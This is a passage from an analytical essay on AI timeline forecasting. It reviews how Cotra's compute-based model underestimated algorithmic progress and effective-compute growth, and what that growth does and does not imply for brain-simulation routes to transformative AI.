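Compute-based forecasts treat every obstacle other than computing power as a delay. That is a fair assumption for an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but a poor one for brain simulation. Nobody has emulated a worm, even though computing power stopped being the obstacle long ago. The incentive to do so was weak, but the incentive to simulate a human brain will also stay weak if ordinary AI keeps getting better.

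### Where the forecast went wrong

Cotra's model has turned out to be wrong about something it listed. In 2025 John Crox compared a later version of it with data from Epoch AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra had assumed about 3.6-fold. At those rates, crossing 12 orders of magnitude takes:

12 / log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years

12 / log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years

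Most of the difference came from algorithms, which became about three times more efficient each year instead of the 1.3 times Cotra had assumed. She had based her figure mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. She then lowered the rate because a transformative system might need progress on several separate problems and researchers could not optimise for it directly. She said she had spent less time on this than on any other part of the model.

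Her adjustment was an allowance for unforeseen difficulty, and it made the forecast worse. It was separate from the 10% reserve, so the model contained two such allowances, only one of which was visible in the weights. To know how cautious a model is, a forecaster has to check every parameter.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also found that the model used single values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in prices where it should have used ranges. As a result, it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. The reserve could not have corrected this, because it covered only the possibility that AI would need more computation than expected.

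Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. Later modellers mostly changed what happens between today and the goal:

- In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. This moved the median from 2053 to 2043, and Crox's corrected inputs moved it again, to 2030.
- The *AI 2027* timelines of 2025, from a group that includes Kokotajlo, start from AI that does well on research benchmarks. They then add time for the gaps between those tests and real work, including gaps that the forecasters haven't named.
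- Astral Codex Ten reports a guess by the same group, AI Futures, that AI would need to handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously improve itself.

Adding time for unnamed gaps is better than ignoring them, but it still treats them as delays. If one of the gaps could not be closed with current methods, a model that only adds months would be too optimistic, however many it added. Setting aside a separate share of probability for that case would lower the early-year probabilities only slightly, as Cotra's table shows, and would make the later ones better reflect the risk.

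### What AI progress says about brain simulation

If effective compute has kept growing 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3, which took about 10²³ FLOP, the largest projects of 2026 are at roughly:

10²³ × 10.7⁶ ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP

This figure is the computation that 2020 methods would need, so the actual number of operations is much smaller. The figure is above the lifetime anchor but about three orders of magnitude below the short-horizon anchor, which assumes a horizon of seconds. By Cotra's figures, nobody has yet used enough computation to test the short-horizon anchor. Astral Codex Ten considers it ruled out because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds. But Cotra's horizon measures how long feedback takes to arrive during training, which can differ from the length of the tasks a trained system can do.

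The same estimate puts AI about six orders of magnitude above GPT-3, the point that Kokotajlo and his reviewers argued about. Kokotajlo thought that the first six orders of magnitude deserved about as much probability as the next six, which with his 80% makes 40% each. If six turn out not to be enough, the chance that 12 are enough falls to:

(0.80 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 67%

It is too early to make that correction in full, because today's systems may still prove transformative as people put them to use. Astral Codex Ten finds that scaling laws have mostly held, which makes failed scaling, one of his listed failure modes, less likely. Removing it from his sum would raise the total from 81% to about 86%.

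None of this evidence comes from a brain simulation. It supports OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7), the programmes closest to existing AI, but its implications for Neuromorph are mixed. The success of large networks of very simple units suggests that a brain-like system may not need much biological detail to become competent. This makes choosing the wrong level of detail less likely to cause Neuromorph to fail, but it also means that the detail may only increase the compute required.

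Most of the growth in effective compute doesn't carry over either. Better training methods for language models don't reduce the number of equations in a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, and the budgets belong to AI companies with no plans to simulate brains. A brain simulation project with a fixed budget and a fixed level of detail would gain mainly from cheaper computing and better simulation software. Cotra assumed that the price of computing halves every two and a half years and levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude. The project would then wait about 50 years for a millionfold increase in computing and would never get the trillionfold one.

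Carlsmith's worry about earlier decades therefore still applies to brain simulation. In 2021 Kokotajlo could point to language models that had improved predictably over several orders of magnitude of compute. The equivalent for brain simulation would be a series of increasingly large models that learned the same tasks through their own plasticity and scored steadily higher as compute increased. No one has produced such a series, even for insects.
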